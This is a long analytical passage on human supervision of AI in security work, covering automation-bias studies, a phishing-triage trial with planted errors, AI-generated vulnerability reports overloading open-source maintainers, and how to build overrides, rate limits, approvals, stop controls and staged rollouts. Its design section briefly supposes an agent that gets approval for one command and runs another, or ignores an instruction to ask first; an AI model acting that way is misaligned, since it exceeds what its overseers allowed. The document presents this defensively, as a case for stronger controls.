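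Bad advice can also lead people to abandon correct judgements. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts made 560 AI-supported estimates of how much of a tissue sample was tumour. In 67 cases, they switched to the AI's side of a critical threshold. This corrected an error in 29 cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

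Complacency means not checking the system's verdicts at all. An analyst who has approved 500 correct verdicts in a row has little reason to open the logs for the next one, so if that verdict is wrong, the analyst never sees the evidence. A more accurate system makes this worse, because the analyst sees fewer errors and gets less practice recognising them.

Alert fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from too many alerts, most of which need no action. It is plausible but hard to measure. Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, compared two groups who judged simulated alerts. According to *Cry Wolf* (2020), the 51 participants each judged 50 alerts. Half the alerts were false for one group and 86 per cent for the other. The group with more false alerts worked more slowly and had lower precision.

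The lower precision does not prove fatigue. Someone who recognises 80 per cent of real attacks and wrongly accepts 20 per cent of false alarms would have a precision of 80 per cent in the first group and 39 per cent in the second, because the second group saw only seven real attacks. The slower pace is a change in behaviour, but alert fatigue usually means dismissing alerts hurriedly. Fifty alerts are also far fewer than an analyst sees in a normal week.

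Loss of skill takes longer to develop. An analyst who spends two years approving a system's conclusions gets little practice at drawing them from raw logs, and may no longer be able to do so when the system fails. Vaccaro and colleagues note that the experiments they pooled cannot show how working with AI affects skill over time. This loss is plausible among security analysts, but it has not been measured.

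The opposite error is distrust, in which people ignore a system that is right. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) describes the 2013 theft of customers' card data from the US retailer Target. A new detection tool found the attackers' malware and raised an alarm. One security team passed the alarm to another, which took no action. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had switched that function off. The paper adds that many security teams do the same because false alarms have made them wary of automatic responses.

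### What studies of security staff have measured

The best-known field trial, *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025), examined how analysts used GPT-4 but did not test supervision. The 45 participants were volunteers at eSentire, a company that monitors other organisations' networks. Between May 2023 and March 2024, they asked 3,090 questions that the model could answer. About 31 per cent concerned computer commands, usually what a command did, and 22 per cent were requests to write or improve text. Only about 4 per cent were requests for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. Use was very uneven, with one analyst asking roughly 600 of the questions.

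Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts want evidence and prefer to make the decision themselves. That may be right, but GPT-4's decisions would often have been poor anyway, because it had no access to eSentire's internal systems and company rules barred analysts from giving it confidential data.

CSIRO (2025), Australia's national science agency, which ran the analysis, presented collaboration between analysts and AI as a way to reduce fatigue and build trust. The study did not measure fatigue or trust, how fast or accurately the analysts worked, or whether GPT-4's answers were correct. A few analysts stopped using the model after wrong answers or a refusal, while others continued despite errors, but Singh and colleagues did not interview them to find out why.

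Most of the 25 practitioners interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) welcomed language models for repetitive work such as writing reports, but a majority rejected them for core decisions such as detecting attacks. Over-reliance on them was a central concern.

*Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences* (Malamas and Koutras, 2026) came closer to testing supervision. Participants sorted simulated alerts with the help of an AI tool that was sometimes misleading. Some gradually accepted more of its recommendations and decided faster. Others, who encountered errors early, kept checking everything by hand and often overruled the tool even after it had improved. Participants also accepted recommendations more readily when they were worded assertively.

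These patterns are believable, but the evidence for them is thin. Malamas and Koutras do not report how many people took part or how large the effects were, and not all the participants were security analysts. They also compare people who encountered an early error with people who did not, although everyone saw the same alerts in the same order. The two groups may instead differ in whether they noticed the early errors.

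### A trial with planted errors

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) provides the numbers for the formula. The trial tested Microsoft's agent for judging emails that employees report as suspicious. Bono, who works at Microsoft, recruited 167 outside security analysts and gave each 25 real emails to classify as malicious or harmless. One group worked without the agent, a second saw the agent's verdict and explanation for each email, and a third received the emails in the agent's order without knowing that an agent was involved.

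The agent had made no mistakes on the emails in the collection, so Bono planted two wrong verdicts in each set of 25. One called a malicious email harmless and the other called a harmless email malicious, both with a plausible explanation. The planted errors matched Microsoft's own measurements, in which the agent catches about 80 per cent of malicious emails.

The analysts who saw the agent's verdicts failed to correct the false "harmless" verdict 46 per cent of the time, while analysts without the agent misjudged the same kind of email 17 per cent of the time. This difference of 29 percentage points directly measures automation bias among security professionals. For the false "malicious" verdict, the two groups did about equally badly (54 and 48 per cent wrong).

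Overall, the analysts corrected half of the agent's errors and overruled about 14 per cent of its correct verdicts. With *a* = 0.92, *c* would have to be 11.5 times as large as *w*, but it was less than four times as large. The first three rows of the table follow from Bono's rates for each kind of email. The last row combines them for the case where analysts check only the emails that the agent calls malicious, as in Microsoft's product.

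| Who decides | Malicious emails caught | Harmless emails cleared | All verdicts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts alone | 82% | 64% | 68% |
| Agent alone | 80% | 95% | 92% |
| Analysts checking every verdict | 81% | 84% | 83% |
| Analysts checking only "malicious" verdicts | 70% | 97% | 92% |

Analysts who checked every verdict caught hardly any more malicious emails than the agent alone, and they raised about three times as many false alarms. The agent alone still scores higher when missing a malicious email counts for more than a false alarm. The trial gave four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one, and under that scoring the agent alone would have earned 35 of 40 points, compared with 33 for the analysts with the agent.

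Bono recommends not showing analysts the emails the agent calls harmless, because they mostly agree with those verdicts. But analysts caught 54 per cent of the attacks the agent had missed, and they would catch none of these if the emails were hidden. The main advantage is speed. Bono calculates that analysts found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, and attributes 83 per cent of that gain to having fewer harmless emails to read. The calculation uses the real share of attacks among the emails and the agent's perfect record on those emails.

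The trial probably underestimates what analysts can do in their own organisations, because the emails came from Microsoft employees and outside analysts couldn't know which suppliers or projects were real. The collection contained only 11 malicious emails, and each analyst saw just one planted error of each kind. Even so, the gap between 83 and 92 per cent is large enough that a company should not assume its reviewers improve a good agent.

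Analysts increasingly judge cases from model-written summaries. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) cites a study with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, in which fully automatic summaries often left out critical details or introduced factual errors. Summaries that an analyst and a model wrote together took less effort than manual ones and were easier to read.

### Are 99 per cent of alerts false?

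The claim that up to 99 per cent of security alerts are false traces back to a paper by Alahmadi and colleagues, which has the number in its title. They surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven SOCs, but did not count any alerts. The figure comes from one lead analyst, who said in an interview, "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives". Researchers had quoted the same figure for intrusion alarms some years earlier, so the analyst may have been repeating a number in circulation.

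The survey answers varied widely. One participant reported that one alert in 100 was a real threat, and another reported 50 in 200.

Alahmadi and colleagues also argue that most of the alarms analysts dismiss are "benign triggers", meaning that the tool was working correctly. For example, a tool may correctly report that a computer runs an outdated and vulnerable version of Java, but the company already knows this and needs the old version for its business. In other cases the rule is crude. One SOC had a customer that sold a piece of furniture called a "drop table", and every sale set off an alarm for a database attack because "drop table" is also a command for deleting part of a database.

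In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) analysed 115 million network alerts that one SOC had recorded from 2018 to 2022. The same SOC had reports of only 227 successful attacks between 2002 and 2022. Unless each attack set off more than about 5,000 alerts on average, over 99 per cent of the alerts had nothing to do with a successful attack. Not all of these were mistakes, since they would include failed attacks and benign triggers, which a detector is right to notice. Even a more accurate detector would keep raising the Java alarm until someone told the system that the company accepts the risk.

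### Do explanations and confidence scores help?

An explanation is meant to help a supervisor see why a verdict is wrong, but it can also make a wrong verdict more convincing. In Bono's trial, every false verdict came with an explanation, and the analysts still accepted half of these verdicts. Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, but they warn that comparing different experiments cannot show that explanations caused the difference.

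*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) compared four displays in a study of 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students. Each person judged four alerts with each display.

| What the display showed | Correct decisions | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| A confidence score | 65% | 18.4 s |
| A short written reason | 71% | 16.7 s |
| What would have changed the verdict | 78% | 21.2 s |
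| A confidence score, with a written reason on request | 82% | 19.1 s |

Written reasons were the quickest to use, but novices sometimes accepted them uncritically. People did better with displays that prompted them to test the verdict than with a score alone, but these displays took more mental effort. For example, a display might show that the alert would have had lower priority if the sender's address were not on a list of known threats.

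Rajhans works for the security company Palo Alto Networks and describes the findings as preliminary. The study had no group without explanations, so it cannot show that any of the displays is better than none. Rajhans also does not report how often the AI was wrong. If it was right 90 per cent of the time, people would have done better with each of the four displays if they had accepted every recommendation.

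A confidence score helps only if it is well calibrated and people use it sensibly. Bono told analysts that 95 per cent of the agent's "harmless" verdicts were correct. They still overruled about 16 per cent of these verdicts, and roughly five out of six of those overrides were wrong. The same analysts also accepted too many of the agent's errors. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) proposes adjusting the display according to how much harm each kind of mistake does, but its planned trial with people has not yet taken place.

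### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

An analyst who decides before seeing the machine's answer cannot be swayed by it. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this idea, called the hybrid confirmation tree, in *Beyond AI advice*. A person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise a second person decides, also without seeing the AI's answer.

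Berger and colleagues tested the method on existing data from ten experiments, on subjects such as skin cancer and fake videos but not security. In all ten, it was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by an average of 4.45 percentage points. It needed the second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases.

The formula shows why a second person helps. If two people must agree to overrule the machine, each is right with probability *h*, and everyone's errors are independent, then *c* = *h*² and *w* = (1 − *h*)². For a system that is right 95 per cent of the time, requiring agreement improves accuracy if *h* is above about 81 per cent. Two analysts who are each right 85 per cent of the time would raise accuracy to 96.5 per cent. A single analyst whose judgement replaced the machine's would have to be right more than 95 per cent of the time to improve accuracy.

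In practice, human and AI errors are not independent, because a case that is hard for the AI is often hard for people too. When the AI was wrong, the method did about 12 percentage points worse than ordinary advice. It did better overall only because the AI was right 77 per cent of the time. A security team that mainly wants to catch a system's rare mistakes should therefore be cautious about using the method. In the phishing trial, with analysts who are right 68 per cent of the time, it would have reached about 86 per cent accuracy, still below the agent's 92 per cent.

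The method also requires a person to judge every case from scratch, the work that automation was supposed to remove. That might be acceptable for hospital servers or a small sample of routine decisions, but not for thousands of alerts a day. A variant that takes less work makes people think of reasons the AI might be wrong before they accept its answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that earlier experiments with such measures reduced over-reliance, but people found the most effective ones frustrating. Singh and colleagues add that such techniques, which include delaying the AI's answer, can also lead people to rely on the AI too little.

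### Planted tests, rotation and training

To tell whether its supervisors help, a company needs to know their *c* and *w*, and it can measure both by planting cases with known answers. *SAIBERSOC* (2020) proposed injecting artificial attacks into the data a SOC monitors and checking whether analysts correctly identified the attackers' and victims' addresses. To test supervision, the company would also have to plant wrong verdicts, as Bono did. For instance, it could label a copy of a known phishing email as harmless.

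Such tests need many cases. If analysts correct 10 of 20 planted errors, their true correction rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27 to 73 per cent. For a system with 95 per cent accuracy, it matters whether *w* is 1 or 5 per cent, and telling these apart takes several hundred correct decisions. Planted errors might also keep analysts alert by exposing them to mistakes more often, but Bono's single short session could not show this.

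Rotating analysts between supervising a system and investigating cases by hand is a sensible precaution, because it should slow their loss of skill. But without measurements of how quickly analysts lose their skills, a SOC can only guess how often to rotate them.

The evidence on training is indirect. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with members of the public on an identification task. When the AI gave wrong advice on easy cases, the cadets' odds of following it were about 60 per cent lower than the public's, after adjusting for factors such as age, sex and practice scores. Cadets differ from the public in many ways besides training, so their training may not explain the difference.

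Expertise in the task also seems to help. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that did not. All four without it had experts doing tasks that fitted their normal work, while five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the outcome. But the professional analysts in Bono's trial, who did a familiar kind of task for performance pay, still missed far more attacks when the agent labelled them harmless. Training for supervisors should therefore probably include practice on the system's actual mistakes, with feedback on each, as well as general warnings about automation bias.

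## Can human reviewers keep up with machine-written findings and patches?

A vulnerability report can take a software maintainer most of a day, whereas a security analyst judges most alerts in minutes. Most open-source maintainers are volunteers. In 2026 machines began to find flaws much faster than maintainers could fix them, and most of the flaws that AI companies have reported still have no patch, according to the companies' own figures.

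### Review as a queue

If the reports arriving each week take more hours to review than a project has available, the backlog grows every week by the difference.

Suppose a project receives 60 reports a week and each takes three hours to review. That is 180 hours of work a week, enough for four and a half people working 40 hours each. Two full-time maintainers who did nothing else would fall behind by 100 hours a week. After ten weeks, a new report would wait about three months for its turn, even if it described the most dangerous flaw in the program.

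The effect of any remedy depends on how the three hours are spent. In this invented example, 40 of the reports are false and take an hour each to dismiss. The other 20 are real and take seven hours each: one to confirm the flaw and six to write, test and release a patch. If a report comes with a machine-written patch, the maintainers need only two hours to review the patch, but if it is wrong they have to write their own.

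| What reaches the maintainers | Hours a week | Full-time people |
|---|---|---|
| All 60 reports | 180 | 4.5 |
| A filter removes 36 of the 40 false reports | 144 | 3.6 |
| Every real report has a correct, tested patch | 100 | 2.5 |
| Both | 64 | 1.6 |
| Both, but 40% of the patches are wrong | 112 | 2.8 |

The filter removes 60 per cent of the reports but only 20 per cent of the work, because false reports take less time to handle. Good patches save more work than the filter does. The two maintainers can keep up only if they have both, and they fall behind again if too many of the patches are wrong. The table does not count the work of filtering and testing, which somebody outside the project has to do or pay for.

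### The maintainers' side

In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), estimates that a popular project used to get two or three reports a week and a less popular one about one a month, while some projects now get hundreds at once. He estimates that each report takes two to eight hours of unbudgeted work. At five hours each, 200 reports would occupy one person full-time for almost six months.

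Many of the people who send these reports cannot answer a maintainer's questions about them, because an AI agent found the flaw and sometimes submitted the report too. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, estimated that fewer than 5 per cent of the reports curl received in 2025 were legitimate. He closed curl's bug bounty, which paid people for reporting vulnerabilities. A month later curl began accepting reports through the HackerOne platform again, but without rewards. Other projects ban anyone who submits bad machine-written reports.

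If 5 per cent of reports were real, filtering would be the better remedy. Of 60 reports, 3 would be real and 57 false, and handling them would take 78 hours in the example. Removing nine tenths of the false reports would save about two thirds of that time.

The underlying problem is that AI has made code easy to generate but not to review, as Saffron (2025) warned in *Your vibe coded slop PR is not welcome*. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026) makes the same point about security reports. Funding has not increased to match the extra work. Zorz (2026), in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*, relays a warning from authors at the Association for Computing Machinery that many projects lack reliable funding for maintenance.

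Machine-written reports have improved, though unevenly. *Vulnerabilities and Best Practices in an LLM World* (2026), by ISRG, the non-profit group behind the Let's Encrypt certificate service, judges that most of these reports were worthless in 2025, while a report in 2026 probably describes a real bug, though often with the wrong severity. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that when the security company Palo Alto Networks scanned its own products, about 30 per cent of the findings were false. That share fell as the company gave the models more information about its systems.

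Better reports can also mean more work. A maintainer can dismiss a false report in an hour, but a real one needs a patch. If all 60 reports in the example were real, handling them would take 420 hours a week instead of 180.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could find flaws in their own software. Anthropic was withholding the model from the public for fear of misuse. It also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Six outside security firms check findings from these scans by reproducing each flaw, judging its severity and writing a report for the maintainers.

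By 22 May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the open-source scans had produced 23,019 findings, of which the model rated 6,202 as high or critical. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and confirmed 90.6 per cent as real, but only 62.4 per cent as high or critical. Maintainers had received 530 reports of high or critical flaws and patched 75.

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained in June that "almost none" of the flaws had been patched and that there was "something fishy" about data outsiders could not inspect. Anthropic had already offered three explanations for the low number of patches. Maintainers were still early in the 90 days they normally get before a flaw becomes public, some patches appear without an announcement and go uncounted, and maintainers were overloaded. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more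 slowly.

Later figures help distinguish between these explanations. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the totals for all severities in May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November.

| Open-source findings | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
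| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

Over those 23 weeks, reports grew by about 150 a week and patches by about 23. Reports without a known patch rose from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. The 90-day period no longer explains much, since every report from May was more than five months old by November. Even all 629 patches would cover only about 40 per cent of those early reports. Uncounted patches and duplicate reports could account for some of the rest. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company lowered several totals in November because it had reported many flaws more than once.

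No human has checked most of the findings. By November the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates and confirmed 94.2 per cent of those they reviewed. But only 1,862 of the 5,087 reports sent to maintainers had gone through this review. Anthropic sent the other 3,225, or 63 per cent, directly, sometimes because maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. The 94.2 per cent rate therefore does not apply to most of the reports maintainers received. It also counts duplicates and real bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix.

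Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Anthropic's summary with its detailed list of findings about five months into the project. The summary reported 421 patched flaws, but the list showed only 202. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3 per cent. Eighteen flaws had been fixed before Anthropic reported them. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, but the comparison uses Anthropic's published records.

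Schneier was therefore right that few of the flaws had patches and that the data were hard to interpret. Overload still seems the most likely main cause, because patching went much faster where companies were fixing their own code. Users of Claude Security, Anthropic's product for businesses, patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities within three weeks of its release. These companies had paid staff and did not have to coordinate with volunteers.

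The inflated severity ratings make the overload worse. A maintainer with time for five reports a week wants to review the five most dangerous, which is difficult if nine out of ten have the same severity rating.

Anthropic has since begun to offer maintainers more help. *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings* (Gooding, 2026) describes a free scanner, introduced in October, that sends maintainers proposed fixes along with its reports. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces $35 million in credits for securing open-source software, after $4 million in donations. The credits pay for the use of Claude, but not for the time people spend reviewing what it writes.

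### Patch the Planet and MDASH

OpenAI and Trail of Bits started Patch the Planet in June 2026, and it divides the work differently. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), engineers first ask the maintainers what help they want. The engineers then use OpenAI's models to search for flaws, reproduce each finding by hand, remove duplicates, correct the severity and write patches. The maintainers decide what to accept.

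In the first week, the engineers opened 64 pull requests and 51 public issues across 19 projects. A list from Trail of Bits (2026) shows that maintainers had merged 37 of the pull requests and closed 19 of the issues with a fix. Some of the merged pull requests added tests, automated checks or new features, so the 37 is not a count of repaired vulnerabilities. The list leaves out most of the flaws that the engineers reported privately, but it includes eight fixes that the maintainers of aiohttp, a Python networking library, wrote and merged within hours of receiving private reports.

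The project's running tally has since reached 2,055 reported issues in 72 codebases, according to Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers*. The engineers have written patches for 679, and maintainers have merged 472. About two thirds of the reported issues, 1,376, have no patch yet. Even a professional team with advanced models and the maintainers' cooperation finds flaws much faster than it fixes them.

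GitHub and its owner Microsoft ran a smaller pilot called Codename MDASH. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, report that it reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects. According to *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, a Microsoft model scanned the code, GitHub's security researchers removed duplicates, and seven Microsoft researchers confirmed each remaining flaw by hand and worked out a fix. They spent about two days on each project. By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the flaws and shipped 14 of those fixes in official releases.

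| | Anthropic's scans | Patch the Planet | MDASH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw findings | 37,966 | Not published | Thousands |
| Reported | 5,087 | 2,055 | 99 |
| Projects | 680 | 72 | 6 |
| Reports per project | 7 | 29 | 17 |
| Patched or merged | 629 (12%) | 472 (23%) | 55 (56%) |

Anthropic sent the fewest reports per project and had the lowest share patched, so the number of reports from one sender does not explain the difference in patch rates. Help with the patches probably explains part of it. But the MDASH projects all came from a GitHub funding programme, and maintainers apply to join Patch the Planet, whereas many of the 680 projects in Anthropic's total never asked for a scan. The three efforts also count different things. Patch the Planet's issues may include ordinary bugs, and only MDASH separates fixes in the code from released fixes, which are the ones that protect users.

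A maintainer of ImageMagick, an image-processing program in the MDASH pilot, said it normally takes 30 minutes to an hour just to read and understand a security report. A checked report with a suggested fix saves much of that time. A maintainer of Netty, a networking framework, said that finding flaws is no longer the bottleneck and that fixing them depends on maintainers' limited time.

### Is reviewing a patch easier than writing one?

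1Password reports that in its study of complex vulnerabilities, one attempt to write and test a patch cost an average of $2.11 with OpenAI's model and $2.81 with Anthropic's. Neither figure includes the cost of confirming that the patch is correct. Mierczuk and colleagues argue that for a complex flaw, confirming this often takes at least as much understanding as writing a good patch. A reviewer would then spend most of the time rejecting bad code, and might as well have written the patch from the start.

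The queue example shows when this argument holds. Let *r* be the hours needed to review a machine-written patch, *m* the hours needed to write one by hand, and *q* the probability that the machine's patch is correct. If the maintainers always recognise a wrong patch and then write their own, the expected time is *r* + (1 − *q*)*m*. This is less than *m* only if

*q* > *r* / *m*

If reviewing a patch takes two hours and writing one takes six, machine-written patches save time only when more than a third of them are correct. At 1Password's rate of 26 per cent, they would increase the work per patch from 6 hours to 6.4. At about 60 per cent, roughly the rate in PatchBench among patches that stopped the original crash, they would reduce it to 4.4 hours. If review takes as long as writing, *r* / *m* is 1 and even perfect patches save no time.

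Wheeler replies that many vulnerabilities are much simpler than the ones 1Password chose, needing changes to only one line or a few adjacent ones, and that AI can be especially good at these once it is told what to fix. The image library's maintainer could review a patch for the missing length check in minutes. Such patches have a low *r* / *m* and a high *q*, so 1Password's argument hardly applies to them.

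Machine validation can help with harder patches. Suppose 60 per cent of patches are correct, automatic tests reject half of the wrong ones, and the system tries again until a patch passes. Then 75 per cent of the patches that reach a person are correct, and the expected time falls from 4.4 hours to 3.5. Good test evidence may also shorten the review. But the wrong patches that pass the tests are also harder for a person to spot, and automation bias makes reviewers more inclined to approve them.

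The comparison with manual work also leaves out human mistakes. flyingpenguin points to freenginx, a web server whose maintainers replaced a Trail of Bits patch with one of their own that let a client crash the program. If a colleague needs two hours to review a handwritten patch, that patch takes eight hours in total, and the machine's patches save time once more than a quarter of them are correct. 1Password's argument is therefore persuasive for complex patches by models that often get them wrong, but it does not justify refusing machine-written patches in general.

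### Making the queue shorter

Trail of Bits advises maintainers to automate the removal of duplicate reports first, because even simple AI tools can compare a new report with the open ones, especially by the lines of code involved. False reports and wrong severities are harder to handle. Without guidance, models tend to rate everything as critical. Documentation of what the project does and does not try to protect against helped most, along with a file with instructions for AI agents to read it. One maintainer in Patch the Planet said that other machine-written reports are usually right that there is a bug but almost always wrong about the project's security model.

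This works only if the people who run the agents use the documentation. A project can encourage them to do so by asking everyone who reports a flaw for a proof of concept and an explanation of which security rule the flaw breaks.

For reviewing the fixes themselves, the main guidance is the guide that OpenSSF (2026) announced in October. Its advice includes the following points:

- Do not presume that a machine-written fix is correct. Verifying it is a separate step from writing it.
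- Check that the fix removes the whole vulnerability, adds no new one and leaves the program working.
- Be most careful with complex flaws and with code that depends on local knowledge. The guide compares AI systems to junior developers, who can write straightforward code but often lack that knowledge.
- Do not assume that these limits are permanent, or that everyone has access to the best models.

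A maintainer can do these checks quickly for a one-line fix. For a 300-line patch, it may be faster to keep the proof of concept and write a new patch, much as aiohttp's maintainers did when they fixed eight flaws from reports alone.

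## How should override, rollback and staged release be built?

Reviewers approve some bad patches, and many containment systems act before anyone reviews their decisions. A company therefore needs overrides and rollbacks to reverse automated decisions. It also needs staged release, which sends a change to a few computers first and to the rest only if those keep working properly, so that fewer computers need a rollback if the change is bad.

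### What makes an override usable

Suppose a containment system isolates a hospital's laboratory server at two in the morning, and the analyst on duty suspects a mistake. The screen has to show what the system did, which logins or commands triggered this, and which wards depend on the server, because a risk score of 0.93 does not help the analyst much. The analyst also needs the authority to reconnect the server, enough time for this to make a difference, and a known state to restore, including the settings and network connections that the isolation changed.

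A company can check whether an override would be fast enough by adding up the time each step takes. If the alert takes 5 minutes to reach the analyst, the evidence 10 minutes to read, a manager's permission 30 minutes and the reconnection 2 minutes, the override takes 47 minutes. That is too slow if the wards can manage for only 20 minutes without test results. Faster software would hardly help, but letting the night analyst decide without a manager's permission would cut the time to 17 minutes.

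### Limits, approvals and expiry

A scope limit restricts which machines and accounts the system may act on, and a rate limit restricts how many it may act on in a given time. If a faulty detection update flags 5,000 laptops within an hour, a limit of 20 isolations an hour leaves 4,980 working while somebody investigates. The limit should cover all the system's rules together, because ten rules with a limit of 20 each could still isolate 200 machines an hour. The limit also caps the damage if an attacker triggers isolations on purpose.

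Rate limits can also block a needed response, since responding to real ransomware on 200 machines would exceed this one too. A system that reaches its limit should therefore call an analyst who can raise it immediately. If it just stops acting, the attack may spread before anyone notices.

Some actions should wait for a person's approval regardless of the system's confidence. The company can list these in advance, for example isolating a protected server, disabling an administrator's account, deleting data, or changing the detection model. Each approval should cover one specific action, such as isolating one server for an hour, and should expire if unused. Otherwise an agent could get approval for one command and run another. The request also has to describe the action's consequences. For the Terraform change discussed earlier, the person should see that the tool will delete the database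 as well as switch on encryption.

The approval check belongs in the system that grants permissions, so that an agent without approval is technically unable to act. Instructing the agent to ask first is much weaker, because it may not follow the instruction.

Automatic blocks should expire. Suppose a system blocks 50 internet addresses a day and one block in a hundred is wrong. If the blocks are permanent and nobody complains, about 180 wrong ones accumulate in a year. If each block ends after 24 hours, an average of half a wrong block is in force at any moment. Expiry works well for addresses, which often pass to new users, but less well for an infected laptop, which is still infected when the isolation ends. For a laptop, the system should prompt an analyst shortly before the deadline to decide whether to extend the isolation. If nobody answers, it should examine the laptop again before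 reconnecting it.

### Stopping the system and going back

A stop control has to work even when the automated system is overloaded, faulty or under an attacker's influence. A button on the product's own web page may fail in these cases because it depends on the software it is supposed to stop. A safer design lets an administrator revoke the account the system uses to act, working from a computer that the system cannot isolate.

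A stop control should also confirm that it has taken effect, since an order that is dropped without an error message, as in the CybORG simulator, would be dangerous here. Staff should test the control regularly.

Stopping the system should block new actions but leave existing ones in place. If the stop button reconnected every isolated machine, it would release the infected ones along with the healthy ones. Analysts should then be able to reverse past actions one at a time or in groups, such as every isolation since the 9 a.m. detection update.

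To roll back, the company needs a copy of the earlier program, settings and data, and someone who has practised restoring them. A new version may convert the database to a format that the old version cannot read. The old program then either cannot use the current data or has to run on the backup, which lacks everything users have entered since it was made.

Rolling back a security patch brings back the vulnerability it fixed. If the patch for the image library broke the mail program's previews, the company could safely return to the old version only while its mail gateway blocked images with long captions. Whoever plans the rollback should therefore prepare such a temporary protection before installing the patch.

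### Logs, and what to learn from overrides

To investigate a mistake, analysts need to know what information was available to the system at the time. Each log entry should include a copy of the evidence, the model version, the threshold, the action, the name of anyone who approved or overrode it and, once known, the outcome. The automated system should be able to add entries but not change or delete them.

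Overrides are unreliable training data because the person who overrides a decision is often wrong. At the rates in Bono's phishing trial, 1,000 verdicts would lead to about 129 mistaken overrides and 40 justified ones. If a model learned from all of them, about three quarters of its examples would be analysts' mistakes.

A company can apply an override immediately but keep it out of the training data until a second analyst, who has seen neither the model's decision nor the first analyst's, reaches the same conclusion, or until an investigation settles the matter. The company should check a sample of accepted decisions in the same way, because analysts can accept wrong decisions. If the same harmless program keeps triggering isolations, a narrow exception with an end date is quicker to add than retraining the model and easier to withdraw.

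### How large should the first stage be?

If a faulty update crashes a share *p* of machines, and the crashes are independent of each other, the probability of at least one crash in a first stage of *n* machines is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For a fault that crashes 1 machine in 200, *p* is 0.005. A first stage of 100 machines has about a 39 per cent chance of showing the fault, so it will miss it more often than not. A stage of 1,000 machines has about a 99 per cent chance. A 95 per cent chance requires 598 machines.

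| Machines in the first stage | Crashes 1 in 20 | Crashes 1 in 200 | Crashes 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 5% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 99% | 39% | 1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 99% | 10% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% |

In a company with 100,000 machines, the 1-in-200 fault would crash about 500 if every machine received the update at once, and about 5 if the company stopped after a first stage of 1,000. Very rare faults will get through the first stage, which is one reason to have several stages of increasing size.

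The formula overestimates the chance of catching a fault because it leaves out crashes with other causes. Suppose 1 machine in 1,000 crashes on an ordinary day. A good update sent to 1,000 machines will be followed by one crash on average, so stopping at the first crash would halt most good updates. If the company stops only at four or more crashes, it halts about 2 per cent of good updates, but it catches the 1-in-200 fault about 85 per cent of the time instead of 99.

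The first stage should include some of every important type of machine, but not both machines in a pair that back each other up. IT departments often test updates on their own laptops, but testing on any number of those won't reveal a fault that affects only cash registers. The stage also has to last long enough for the fault to appear. A crash at startup shows within minutes of a restart, while a broken payroll job may not show until the end of the month.

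### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on each of a customer's computers. According to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company sent its Windows software a content update at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 to gather data on possible new attack techniques. It withdrew the update at 05:27, but Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that more than eight million devices had crashed by then, an average of over 100,000 a minute.

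CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a numerical mismatch much like the one in mruby. The update contained rules for spotting attacks. These rules were defined with 21 input values, but the software supplied only 20. Earlier rules accepted anything as the 21st value, so the software never read it. One of the new rules required a particular 21st value, so the software read past the end of its list and crashed Windows. The tool that checked the rules before release missed the problem because it was also built for 21 values.

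CrowdStrike's software includes learned models, but the company's engineers wrote the faulty rules, which it classed as configuration data, not code. Learned models need the same caution, because a file of model weights can change what a security program does just as much as a file of rules can.

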